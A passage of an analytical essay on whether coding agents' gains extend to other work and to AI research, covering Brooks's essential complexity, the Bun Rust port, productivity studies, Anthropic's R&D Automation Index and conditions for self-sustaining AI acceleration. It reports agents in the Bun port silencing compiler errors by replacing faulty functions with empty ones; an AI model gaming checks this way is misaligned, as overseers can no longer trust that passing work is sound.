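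Interconnects described progress in chat levelling off, even though chat had more users than coding and at least as much commercial importance. This is evidence against effort being the whole explanation for coding's progress. However, Interconnects also reported that OpenAI's work on GPT-5 went largely into controlling costs, and ordinary users may no longer notice improvements in a chatbot that already answers most of their questions well. Mathematics provides better evidence. It has few paying customers, and Anthropic deliberately gave competition problems less weight, yet AI improved at them very quickly. Some companies worked hard on mathematics for other reasons, so its progress doesn't isolate the effect of automatic checks, but it shows that AI can advance in a field without coding's sales.

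Anthropic reports in its filing, as Rijo quotes it, that adoption of Cowork "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". This shows demand for agents outside programming, but it is weak evidence about their skill, because Anthropic had many more customers to offer Cowork to in 2026 than it had for Claude Code in 2025, and Cowork was built on an agent that programmers had spent a year improving. Users who don't code also spend little on average, which suggests that most of them don't yet give Cowork much work.

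A controlled experiment would be more informative. Ye and colleagues have already measured how much a thousand carefully checked coding tasks improve a model. Another team could build a thousand bookkeeping tasks with equally careful checks, train the same model on them with the same computing power, and measure its success on new bookkeeping tasks of similar starting difficulty. A comparable gain would support effort as the main explanation, while a much smaller one would suggest that code has some further advantage, such as the public archive of code the model had already learned from. The team should also publish what the tasks cost to build. If a reliable check costs a hundred times as much for bookkeeping as for code, companies had a good reason to start with code, and money alone would improve models' bookkeeping only slowly.

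If the companies published their quarterly spending on each field, together with scores on a fixed set of tests, outsiders could see whether coding scores began to rise faster than scores in other fields before or after the extra spending. If the scores rose first, that would favor the reply that companies put more effort into coding because it was already giving better returns.

If progress in coding previews progress in other work, a forecaster can estimate the delay between them from past milestones and project it forward. But those milestones date from years when companies were putting unusual effort into code. If that effort explains much of coding's lead, other fields will catch up faster than the past delay suggests once companies turn to them. A company's decision to hire accountants and build training environments for bookkeeping may then be a better warning sign than another rise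 in its coding scores.

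## Whether the hard part of software is being automated

Effort and money have made coding agents good at writing code. Whether this automates software engineering depends on how much of the job is writing code, which programmers were arguing about decades before language models existed. If agents have taken over only the mechanical part, the special-case reading is right that their progress is a poor guide to work that depends on judgement. Their progress is a much better guide to law or management if they are also getting better at deciding what to build.

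### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, predicted that no single advance in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Fred Brooks, an American computer scientist, divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential complexity belongs to the problem. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as an awkward language or a slow computer. (He took "accidental" from Aristotle and meant incidental, not unlucky.)

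Somebody at the online shop has to decide what a page displays for a product without reviews, whether reviews imported from another site count towards the rating, and whether a product with a single five-star review should rank above a rival that averages 4.8 across 300 reviews. These decisions would be just as hard in any programming language. The crash when Python tries to add the text "5" to a number is an accidental difficulty, because storing ratings as numbers would prevent it.

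Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part stays hard. Programmers merge any two parts of a program that are alike, so a bigger program has more different parts and many more ways for them to interact. Software must also follow other people's rules, such as tax law or a payment company's data format, and redesigning the program can't simplify those rules. Users keep asking for changes. Finally, software is invisible, so while an architect can spot a missing door on a floor plan, no single diagram captures everything that matters about a program.

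The large productivity gains before 1986 came from removing accidental difficulties. High-level languages, for example, freed programmers from thinking about the machine's internal storage, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain. Brooks thought the remaining accidental difficulties were smaller, so removing them would bring smaller gains.

Brooks expected little from artificial intelligence, because the hard thing about software was "deciding what to say, not saying it". Automatic programming, which meant generating a program from a statement of the problem, worked for special cases such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts already know how to choose a method. He found it hard even to imagine how it could extend to ordinary software. He was wrong about that, because a coding agent can act on "Stop the product pages crashing", which states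 a problem and no method.

He was more hopeful about expert systems, programs that apply a stored set of rules to the facts of a case. Such a system might advise programmers on which tests to run, and its greatest benefit would be to give beginners the accumulated wisdom of the best programmers. The obstacle was finding experts who could explain what they knew, then turning their explanations into rules. Pretraining on public code avoided this obstacle, since a model learns the habits of millions of programmers directly from their code.

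### The limit on the gain

Brooks's prediction rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a project takes one year, and a tool speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor of *k*. The other work still takes 1 − *a* years, and the faster work takes *a*/*k* years, so the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

*Against essential and accidental complexity*, a critique of Brooks, identifies this as Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *a*), however large *k* is, so removing half the work at most doubles output. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths, and at exactly nine tenths the tool would have to do its share instantly.

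| Share of the work that the tool speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Increasing the tool's speedup from 10 times to 100 times raises total output by only 9% in the first row, but more than fivefold in the last. Years of rising coding scores could therefore have hardly any effect on how much software people finish, or a very large one, depending on *a*.

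The formula describes a fixed project, so it leaves out projects that nobody would have started without the tool. It also leaves out work that the tool creates, such as reading what an agent wrote. If half the work in a one-year project becomes instant but checking adds a fifth of a year, the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 1.4 instead of 2.

### How much of the work is accidental

In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, his 1995 reply to critics, Brooks put the accidental share at "about half or less". He called this an opinion and said measurement could settle it. He pointed out that none of his critics had claimed a share as large as nine tenths.

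*Out of the Tar Pit* (Moseley and Marks, 2006) accepts Brooks's division but denies that most of the remaining complexity is essential. It counts complexity as essential only if it is inherent in the problem as users see it. Everything a team wouldn't have to face in an ideal world is accidental, including complexity that comes from making a program fast. Suppose the shop's programmer stores a copy of each product's average rating so that pages load quickly. She must now update the copy whenever a customer posts a review, and if she forgets, the page displays an old rating. This complexity is accidental because the owner never asked for a copy. Much of what programmers call design consists of problems like this.

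If the accidental share is 80%, the maximum gain is fivefold, not twofold. But Moseley and Marks wanted to remove accidental complexity by using a different programming style and a stricter way of organizing data. An agent that quickly writes the code for updating the stored ratings leaves that complexity in place, and the next person or agent to change the page has to deal with it.

Measuring the share is also harder than Brooks implied. A record of a programmer's week can list hours of coding, meetings and review, but an hour of debugging could be either essential or accidental work. Brooks divided debugging by the cause of the bug, so somebody would have to sort the bugs one at a time. Failing to foresee an exception is a conceptual mistake, while mishandling the computer's memory is a mistake of representation. The answer would also soon be out of date, because once agents do most of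 the accidental work, most of the programmer's remaining hours are essential.

### Naur on what programmers know

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the hard part of programming is mental. He considered the programmers' "theory" of the program to be the main product and the code secondary. Programmers who have this theory can explain how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand.

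His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full code, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's personal advice. Even so, several of its proposed additions ignored features the design already had and would have wrecked its simplicity. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

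A coding agent is often in the second group's position, without anyone to ask. That may be one reason maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches in METR's study.

Naur also thought that nobody could write such a theory down as rules, because it depends on recognizing similarities, as people do with faces and tunes, and no list of criteria can capture these. This was a good argument against the rule-based AI of 1985, but it is weak against neural networks, which learned to recognize faces without such a list. Missing information is a more serious obstacle for an agent. There may be no record, for example, of why the shop's owner rejected zero stars.

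### Whether agents can do the essential work

The modern reply to Brooks is that agents now specify and design software as well as write it. Agents have always made small decisions about what to build, as the online shop's agent did when it chose the words "No reviews yet". It is much less clear how well they make large ones.

Agents can also help with essential work indirectly. Brooks recommended building rough prototypes early because he believed clients can't fully specify a program until they have tried some versions of it. An agent could make three versions of a review page in an afternoon, and the shop's owner might discover that she wants none of them. She still makes the decision, but sooner and with better information. Brooks listed prototyping among the promising ways to reduce the essential difficulty of software, so by his own argument faster coding should do more than remove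 accidental work. I think this is the best reason to doubt that his limit will be as strict as the formula suggests.

There is little direct evidence about large decisions. The agents that wrote descriptions and tests for CodeMidas did not have to decide what to build, because the features already existed. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, which does require that decision, its staff considered none of the results useful.

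### The Bun port

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he has an interest in a flattering account. But even Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig and a harsh critic of the project, admits in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that he hadn't thought the technology was ready for this.

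Zig relies on programmers to release memory that a program no longer needs, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each change, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied the corrections. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests, until the whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

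Sumner watched the process and changed it when it went wrong. At one stage, agents were removing compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them.

Nearly all of the essential work was complete before the agents started. The Zig program already defined how Bun should behave, and Sumner told the agents to keep its architecture. Bun's team had written the tests in a third language, so they worked on both versions, and on Linux they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. In Brooks's terms, the port kept the conceptual structure and changed its representation. Even the port's purpose, reducing memory mistakes, was accidental in Brooks's sense, since he used such mistakes as an example of a flaw in representation.

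The port is therefore good evidence that *k* can be very large. If Sumner's estimate is right, one engineer did in 11 days what would have taken three engineer-years, roughly a hundredfold reduction in engineers' time. The port provides little evidence about *a*. In a test of essential work, agents would have to work out from users' needs what a tool like Bun should do, without seeing the old code or tests.

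Sumner himself made the two biggest decisions, which were to translate everything at once instead of in stages and to keep the Rust code close to the Zig code so that the team could still maintain it. The second decision fits Naur's view well, because a literal translation preserved the programmers' theory of the program. A redesign to make the code more natural in Rust would have partly destroyed that theory, and much of that work is still to come.

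The port also introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and stopped working. In one case, a line of Zig both checked a condition and added a file to a list. The equivalent check in Rust is removed from the finished program, so the file was never added. The agents' literal translation had changed what the line did, but the test suite still passed.

Kelley asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to validate a million lines of new code. He is right that passing them couldn't establish that the new code was sound, and Sumner read a lot of it but doesn't claim to have read it all. But testing was easier than usual because the tests mainly had to reveal differences from an existing program, and the reviewing agents could also compare the two versions directly. The Rust version seems to have worked in practice. Sumner says that Claude Code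 has run on it since June and that barely anyone noticed, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his own copy.

The speed-up formula understates the benefit because the realistic alternative was no port. Bun's team would never have stopped fixing bugs and adding features for a year to do it by hand. Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concludes that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. If he is right, Bun's design and tests are more worth protecting than the code in any particular language.

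### Effects on finished software

Most measures of AI's role in programming count the code AI writes. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier trained to recognize AI-written Python to estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. A function counts as AI-written whether the model devised it or a programmer dictated every detail, so the figure can't distinguish essential from accidental work.

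A better approach is to follow the effect of AI from code through to software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) does this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active a year earlier, because developers in the same year who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

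| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still need people. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort. The results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. If the earlier stage's output has weight *θ* in the next stage and becomes unlimited, the next stage's output grows by a factor of at most (1 − *θ*)<sup>−1/3</sup>. With a weight of one half, the gain is at most 26%, compared with the doubling that Brooks's formula allows. In Brooks's formula, programmers can spend the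 time they save on the remaining work. This calculation keeps their effort at later stages fixed, so it probably describes the short run better than the long run.

The study can't show that deciding what to build is the bottleneck. A release counts once whether it contains one new feature or fifty. Review and packaging, which are separate from deciding what to build, can also delay a release. The data come from public projects and from people who adopted the tools by the end of 2025, so they omit most company software and the newest agents.

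App marketplaces provide limited evidence about whether people want the extra software. New apps have appeared faster since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. Many of the new apps may have solved nobody's problem, which would be an essential failure, or users may take a long time to find good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

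Checking an agent's work can take more time than the agent saves. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. The random assignment makes this strong evidence about the tools of that time, but today's agents are far more capable. Demirer and colleagues cite this trial along with other studies of agents that found productivity gains of 35–40%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) describes how the burden of checking grew at a company whose management had imposed a "2x mandate" for AI-assisted work. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped partly by cutting back on human review. The share of pull requests that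 at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, though their tasks may have been harder. The number of changes later reverted grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so quality did not obviously collapse.

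Review bears more directly on essential work than a count of releases, because a reviewer can object that a change doesn't fit the design or that nobody needs it. Almost a third of this company's pull requests now get no human review. Reversals reveal only the mistakes that somebody notices, usually soon after the change. In Naur's example, programmers who lacked the original group's understanding took about ten years to ruin the compiler's design, while the company's record under heavy AI use covers little more than one year.

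## How much of AI research is software engineering

According to the engine reading, better coding agents speed up AI research. As in Brooks's argument, the size of the speedup depends on the share of the work that the tool can speed up. AI researchers spend part of their week programming and part deciding what to program, and it is surprisingly hard to find out how much time goes to each.

### One experiment from start to finish

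Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn better if she removed duplicate web pages from its training data. She first decides to spend a week on this question rather than on one of a dozen others. She plans a comparison between two small models of the same size, one trained with the duplicates and one without. Then she writes a program that finds near-identical pages and changes the code that feeds text to the model. One training run crashes overnight, so she corrects a setting and restarts it. The model trained without duplicates scores one point higher, and she has to judge whether the gain is luck and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger. Finally, she writes up the result for her colleagues.

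In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, published a breakdown of AI R&D (the research and engineering work that produces better AI systems) into more than sixty tasks. It rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Epoch drew up the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt. The researcher's week fits it well:

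| Category | Her work | When she learns whether she did it well |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing this question over the others | Perhaps never, since she doesn't see what the others would have shown |
| Design | Planning a fair comparison | After the results, if at all |
| Build | Writing the program that finds duplicates | Within minutes if it crashes, much later if it is quietly wrong |
| Run | Starting the training and restarting it after the crash | Within hours |
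| Analyze | Judging whether a one-point gain is real | When somebody repeats the experiment on a larger model |
| Communicate | Writing up the result | When colleagues use it or ignore it |

Build and Run are software engineering in the ordinary sense, and they provide most of the execution feedback that coding agents learn from. But in research code, unlike most of the online shop's code, a serious mistake may not crash anything. If the program also deletes every page that quotes another page, both models still train normally and the researcher gets a wrong number. She will find the mistake only if the number looks suspicious, so this kind of debugging belongs partly to Analyze. Analyze also involves software engineering, because much of it consists of writing short programs that draw charts.

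### The missing time-use data

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Epoch, 2024) sorts researchers' work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The researchers Epoch interviewed disagreed widely about how fast and how far automation would go, but all of them concentrated on software engineering in their forecasts. Those forecasts show where researchers expected automation to start, but they don't measure how researchers spent their hours.

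There seem to be no good published figures on how the staff of a leading AI company divide their time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the split of research spending among people, data, computing power for experiments and AI models' own work as one of the biggest unknowns in the subject, and ask companies to publish it. Even that split would only separate the cost of people from the cost of machines. Counting engineers and researchers wouldn't help much either, because researchers write code too.

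Without data, the speed-up formula can only show what different shares would imply. Suppose the researcher's experiment takes 40 hours of her time, of which 24, or 60%, are engineering. An agent that makes the engineering four times faster cuts those 24 hours to 6. The whole experiment now takes 22 hours, so she works about 1.8 times as fast. If the engineering took no time at all, she would still need the other 16 hours, which limits the gain to 2.5 times. The 60% is invented, and the answer changes a lot with it:

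| Engineering's share at the start | Overall speed-up if engineering is 4 times faster | Ceiling | Engineering's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 27% |
| 80% | 2.5 | 5 | 50% |

The last column shows why a time-use survey that a company carries out now could be misread. If engineering took 60% of researchers' time before coding agents made it four times faster, it would take 27% afterward. A survey that found 27% therefore wouldn't show that agents matter little to AI research. It would mean that further speedups in engineering could make research at most about 1.4 times faster, but it wouldn't measure the gain that had already happened.

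### What Anthropic's staff say about their own speed

Anthropic has published more about its internal work than its rivals have, and much of that information comes from asking employees. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive (Anthropic, 2025). For a year earlier, they reported 28% and 20%. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Respondents mostly did the high-level thinking themselves, and also made the design decisions that required knowledge of the organization or "taste". They reported the smallest gains in design and planning.

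In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI, a multiple that researchers call uplift. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

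By October the self-reported figure had reached 12. The Indian Express gives this as the average answer from users of the most capable internal model, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes it as the upper end. The figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack that people answered with little effort, and METR called it very weak evidence. METR itself estimates a near doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

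The formula may partly explain how people can be 12 times as productive at a company that moves twice as fast. If employees were thinking mainly of engineering, and engineering was 60% of the work, a 12-fold gain there would speed up the whole by 2.2 times. This doesn't confirm the 60% figure, because any share from about 25% to 73% would give a result within METR's range. The pace at which benchmark scores rise is also a different measure from the amount of research people finish.

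People also use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. No company would have had an engineer spend that long on it, so the fixes were valuable but didn't save Anthropic four years of work. In the 2025 survey, employees estimated that such extra work made up 27% of what they did with Claude.

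The surveys could be better. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on an earlier staff survey, and asked for a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Companies don't necessarily exaggerate, though. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

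### Counting the code instead

Records of merged code don't rely on self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code.

In one of METR's *Notes*, from July 2026, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise still implies a large effect, with coding agents alone more than doubling an individual researcher's output under standard economic assumptions. The simplest model of this kind sets research output proportional to *C*<sup>*s*</sup>*W*<sup>1−*s*</sup>, where *C* is the amount of code, *W* is all the other work and *s* is coding's weight. If *W* stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by 8<sup>*s*</sup>. That is 2 if *s* is one third and about 3.5 if *s* is 60%, so the result depends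 on *s*, which is unknown. The model also probably overstates the gain, because it assumes that extra code can make up fairly well for a shortage of other work. Demirer and colleagues' data on GitHub developers suggest that it does so poorly.

Epoch AI tried to measure the output of OpenAI's engineers from outside. It had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each merged change by 41 core contributors to Codex's public code. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained an estimated 24 hours or more of such work, which nobody could do in a day without help. Epoch compares this with 2% a year earlier, but that was only two days out of 101. The third quarter of 2025 is a more reliable baseline because it covers 422 days, of which 0.7% passed the 24-hour mark.

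Some engineers now do more in a day than was possible before, but on about three-quarters of the days the estimate was under 12 hours. The estimates are also imprecise, since for the median change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

### Handing agents a piece of research

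Tests of AI agents give more direct evidence of where engineering ends and research begins, and the agents' clearest success is on a task with a fixed goal. With each new model, Anthropic supplies code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is and isn't a speed-up of real training. Still, the results show that Claude models went from roughly human performance to far better within a year on a task scored by running time.

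Anthropic's next experiment left more to the agents. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of a gap that the method closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared what they found, recovered 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

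The agents designed every experiment, which goes well beyond coding. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents got a score after each attempt, much as a programmer gets test results. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a week, and the method they found did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Agents have done worse on research that has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers behind that work rejected both resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two case studies can't establish a failure rate, and the researchers may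 have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions their own way. Still, these results are what we would expect if Build and Run were largely automated and the other categories weren't.

OpenAI's claim falls between these results. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. This help takes up some of a researcher's time. If she spends two hours helping with a task that would have taken her six, her productivity on that task at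 most triples.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish a measure of how much of its R&D Claude performs, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the upper levels and the results for August:

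| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, tests a solution and puts it into use | None |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a human supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does less, or nothing | Less than 10% |

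In the duplicates experiment, Claude would be at AL3 if the researcher told it to write the program, checked the program, and then told it to start the training. It would be at AL4 if she asked it to find out whether removing duplicates helps and monitored its progress. It would be at AL5 if, without being asked, it suspected that the duplicates were a problem and cleaned the training data.

The share of work at AL4 was under 1% in February, so it rose enormously in six months. But because this measure counts only work above a threshold, it can jump even when the underlying change is gradual. If much of the work was just below the threshold in February, a modest improvement would have moved a lot of it across. Most of the work was at AL3 in August, so another jump is quite possible.

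Anthropic worked out the levels from Slack messages and other internal records, and it notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was rating reports of its own work. The trend may still be right, but it would be much easier to believe if an outside team rated a sample of the same records. More fundamentally, AL4 leaves the choice of task to people, so the index could reach 100% at AL4 with humans still choosing every question that Anthropic investigates.

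### Whether models will acquire research taste

Research taste is judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. It covers most of Decide and much of Design and Analyze. Cunningham and colleagues use agents' lack of taste as their example of how human labor could become a bottleneck. Agents could speed up some parts of research, but the rest would still depend on people.

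That describes the present well enough. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a summary of METR's findings about Anthropic by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders. He writes that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. The rejected papers and the useless evaluations that models designed for METR support this. The disagreement is about whether this limitation will last.

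Anthropic suspects that research taste is an ability models lack for a while and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny. Its best evidence comes from 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic showed models the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

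With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The percentages themselves are easier to misread, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was about to go wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestion only about 20% of the time. If a researcher were about to go wrong in one decision out of ten, always following Mythos Preview would improve on her own choice in about 24% of cases and do no better, or worse, in the rest. She would do better to ask for its opinion when she already has doubts.

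The comparison with jokes is weaker than it looks, because people have written a great deal about why jokes are funny, while researchers seldom publish the directions they abandoned or their reasons. However, AI companies have internal records of failed experiments, which may be valuable data for training models to judge research directions.

Wei's verifier's law suggests that models won't acquire research taste all at once. If a researcher has to choose between two fixes for an unstable training run, she can try both and know by the evening which is better. An AI company could build thousands of such choices into training environments. But people learn whether a two-year research program was worth starting only once, two years later, and they never see how the alternative would have turned out. Models should therefore get good at small decisions well before large ones. Anthropic's 129 moments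 are all small decisions, so we can learn little from them about the decisions the skeptics have in mind.

Agents might also need less taste than people do. If a good researcher's ideas work one time in five and an agent's work one time in fifty, the agent can match the researcher by trying ten times as many. Anthropic makes a similar point when it says that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas on the level of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. Trying more ideas works as long as experiments are cheap. If each idea had to be tested on a very large model, the agent's forty-five extra failures per success would be too expensive.

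Even if Claude never develops good taste, Anthropic expects the acceleration to compound, because setting the direction is a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction were 5% and agents did the rest instantly, the formula would cap the speedup at 20 times, compared with 2.5 times in the invented example. Anthropic gives no time-use data to support its estimate, which seems low if it has to include deciding which results to trust. The fraction is also likely to grow. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with these models, now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue, and somebody has to choose among them.

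## Whether faster engineering makes AI improve faster

A company whose researchers get twice as much done should make faster progress, but the speedup could happen only once. Progress keeps accelerating only if each better model helps researchers enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. They give a condition for it and roughly check whether AI companies meet it.

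### Once around the loop

Suppose the researcher who removed duplicate pages finds that this makes training 10% more efficient. With the same chips, her company can now train a slightly more capable model. That model is a slightly better coding agent, so she and her colleagues get more research done, and some of their research makes training more efficient again. This second gain could easily be smaller than the first, because removing duplicates was easy and the next improvement will take more work.

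Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in this loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. The acceleration sustains itself if the return to research, times the response of research effort to capability, times the response of capability to algorithms, is more than 1:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

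Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing to train a model of a given capability. *Ȧ* is how fast *A* improves, *R* is research effort, *C* is capability, and *ε* with two subscripts is the elasticity of the first quantity with respect to the second. The fraction is the return to research. Its numerator measures how much faster improvements arrive when effort rises. Its denominator grows as past improvements use up the easy ideas, which lowers the return.

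Their current estimates multiply to about 0.59. With that product, the researcher's 10% gain leads to further gains of 5.7%, then 3.3%, then 1.9%. The gains shrink toward zero, but efficiency ends up about 26% higher instead of 10%. A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still more than double the effect of what people and chips contribute. With a product of 1.1, the gains would keep growing, from 10% to 11% to 12% and so on.

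*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a closely related threshold for a quantity it calls a reproduction number, as in epidemics. This number is the research gain from a better model, after losses in review, testing and deployment, divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. In the paper's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing this number.

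Burtsev also shows that looking at one company can be misleading, because companies learn from each other. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from its rival's. Together their number is 1.1, which is enough to sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

### Where the calibration's numbers come from

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

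| Term | Value | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each roughly tripled every year | Estimates of efficiency growth differ widely |
| Response of research effort to capability | 0.09 per index point | Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity | Self-reported, and covers only human work |
| Response of capability to algorithms | 6.5 | Index scores of models trained with different amounts of computing | Assumes better algorithms act like extra chips |

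A value of 6.5 means that doubling training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 index points (6.5 × ln 2). With the other two terms set at 1 and 6.5, the remaining term has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

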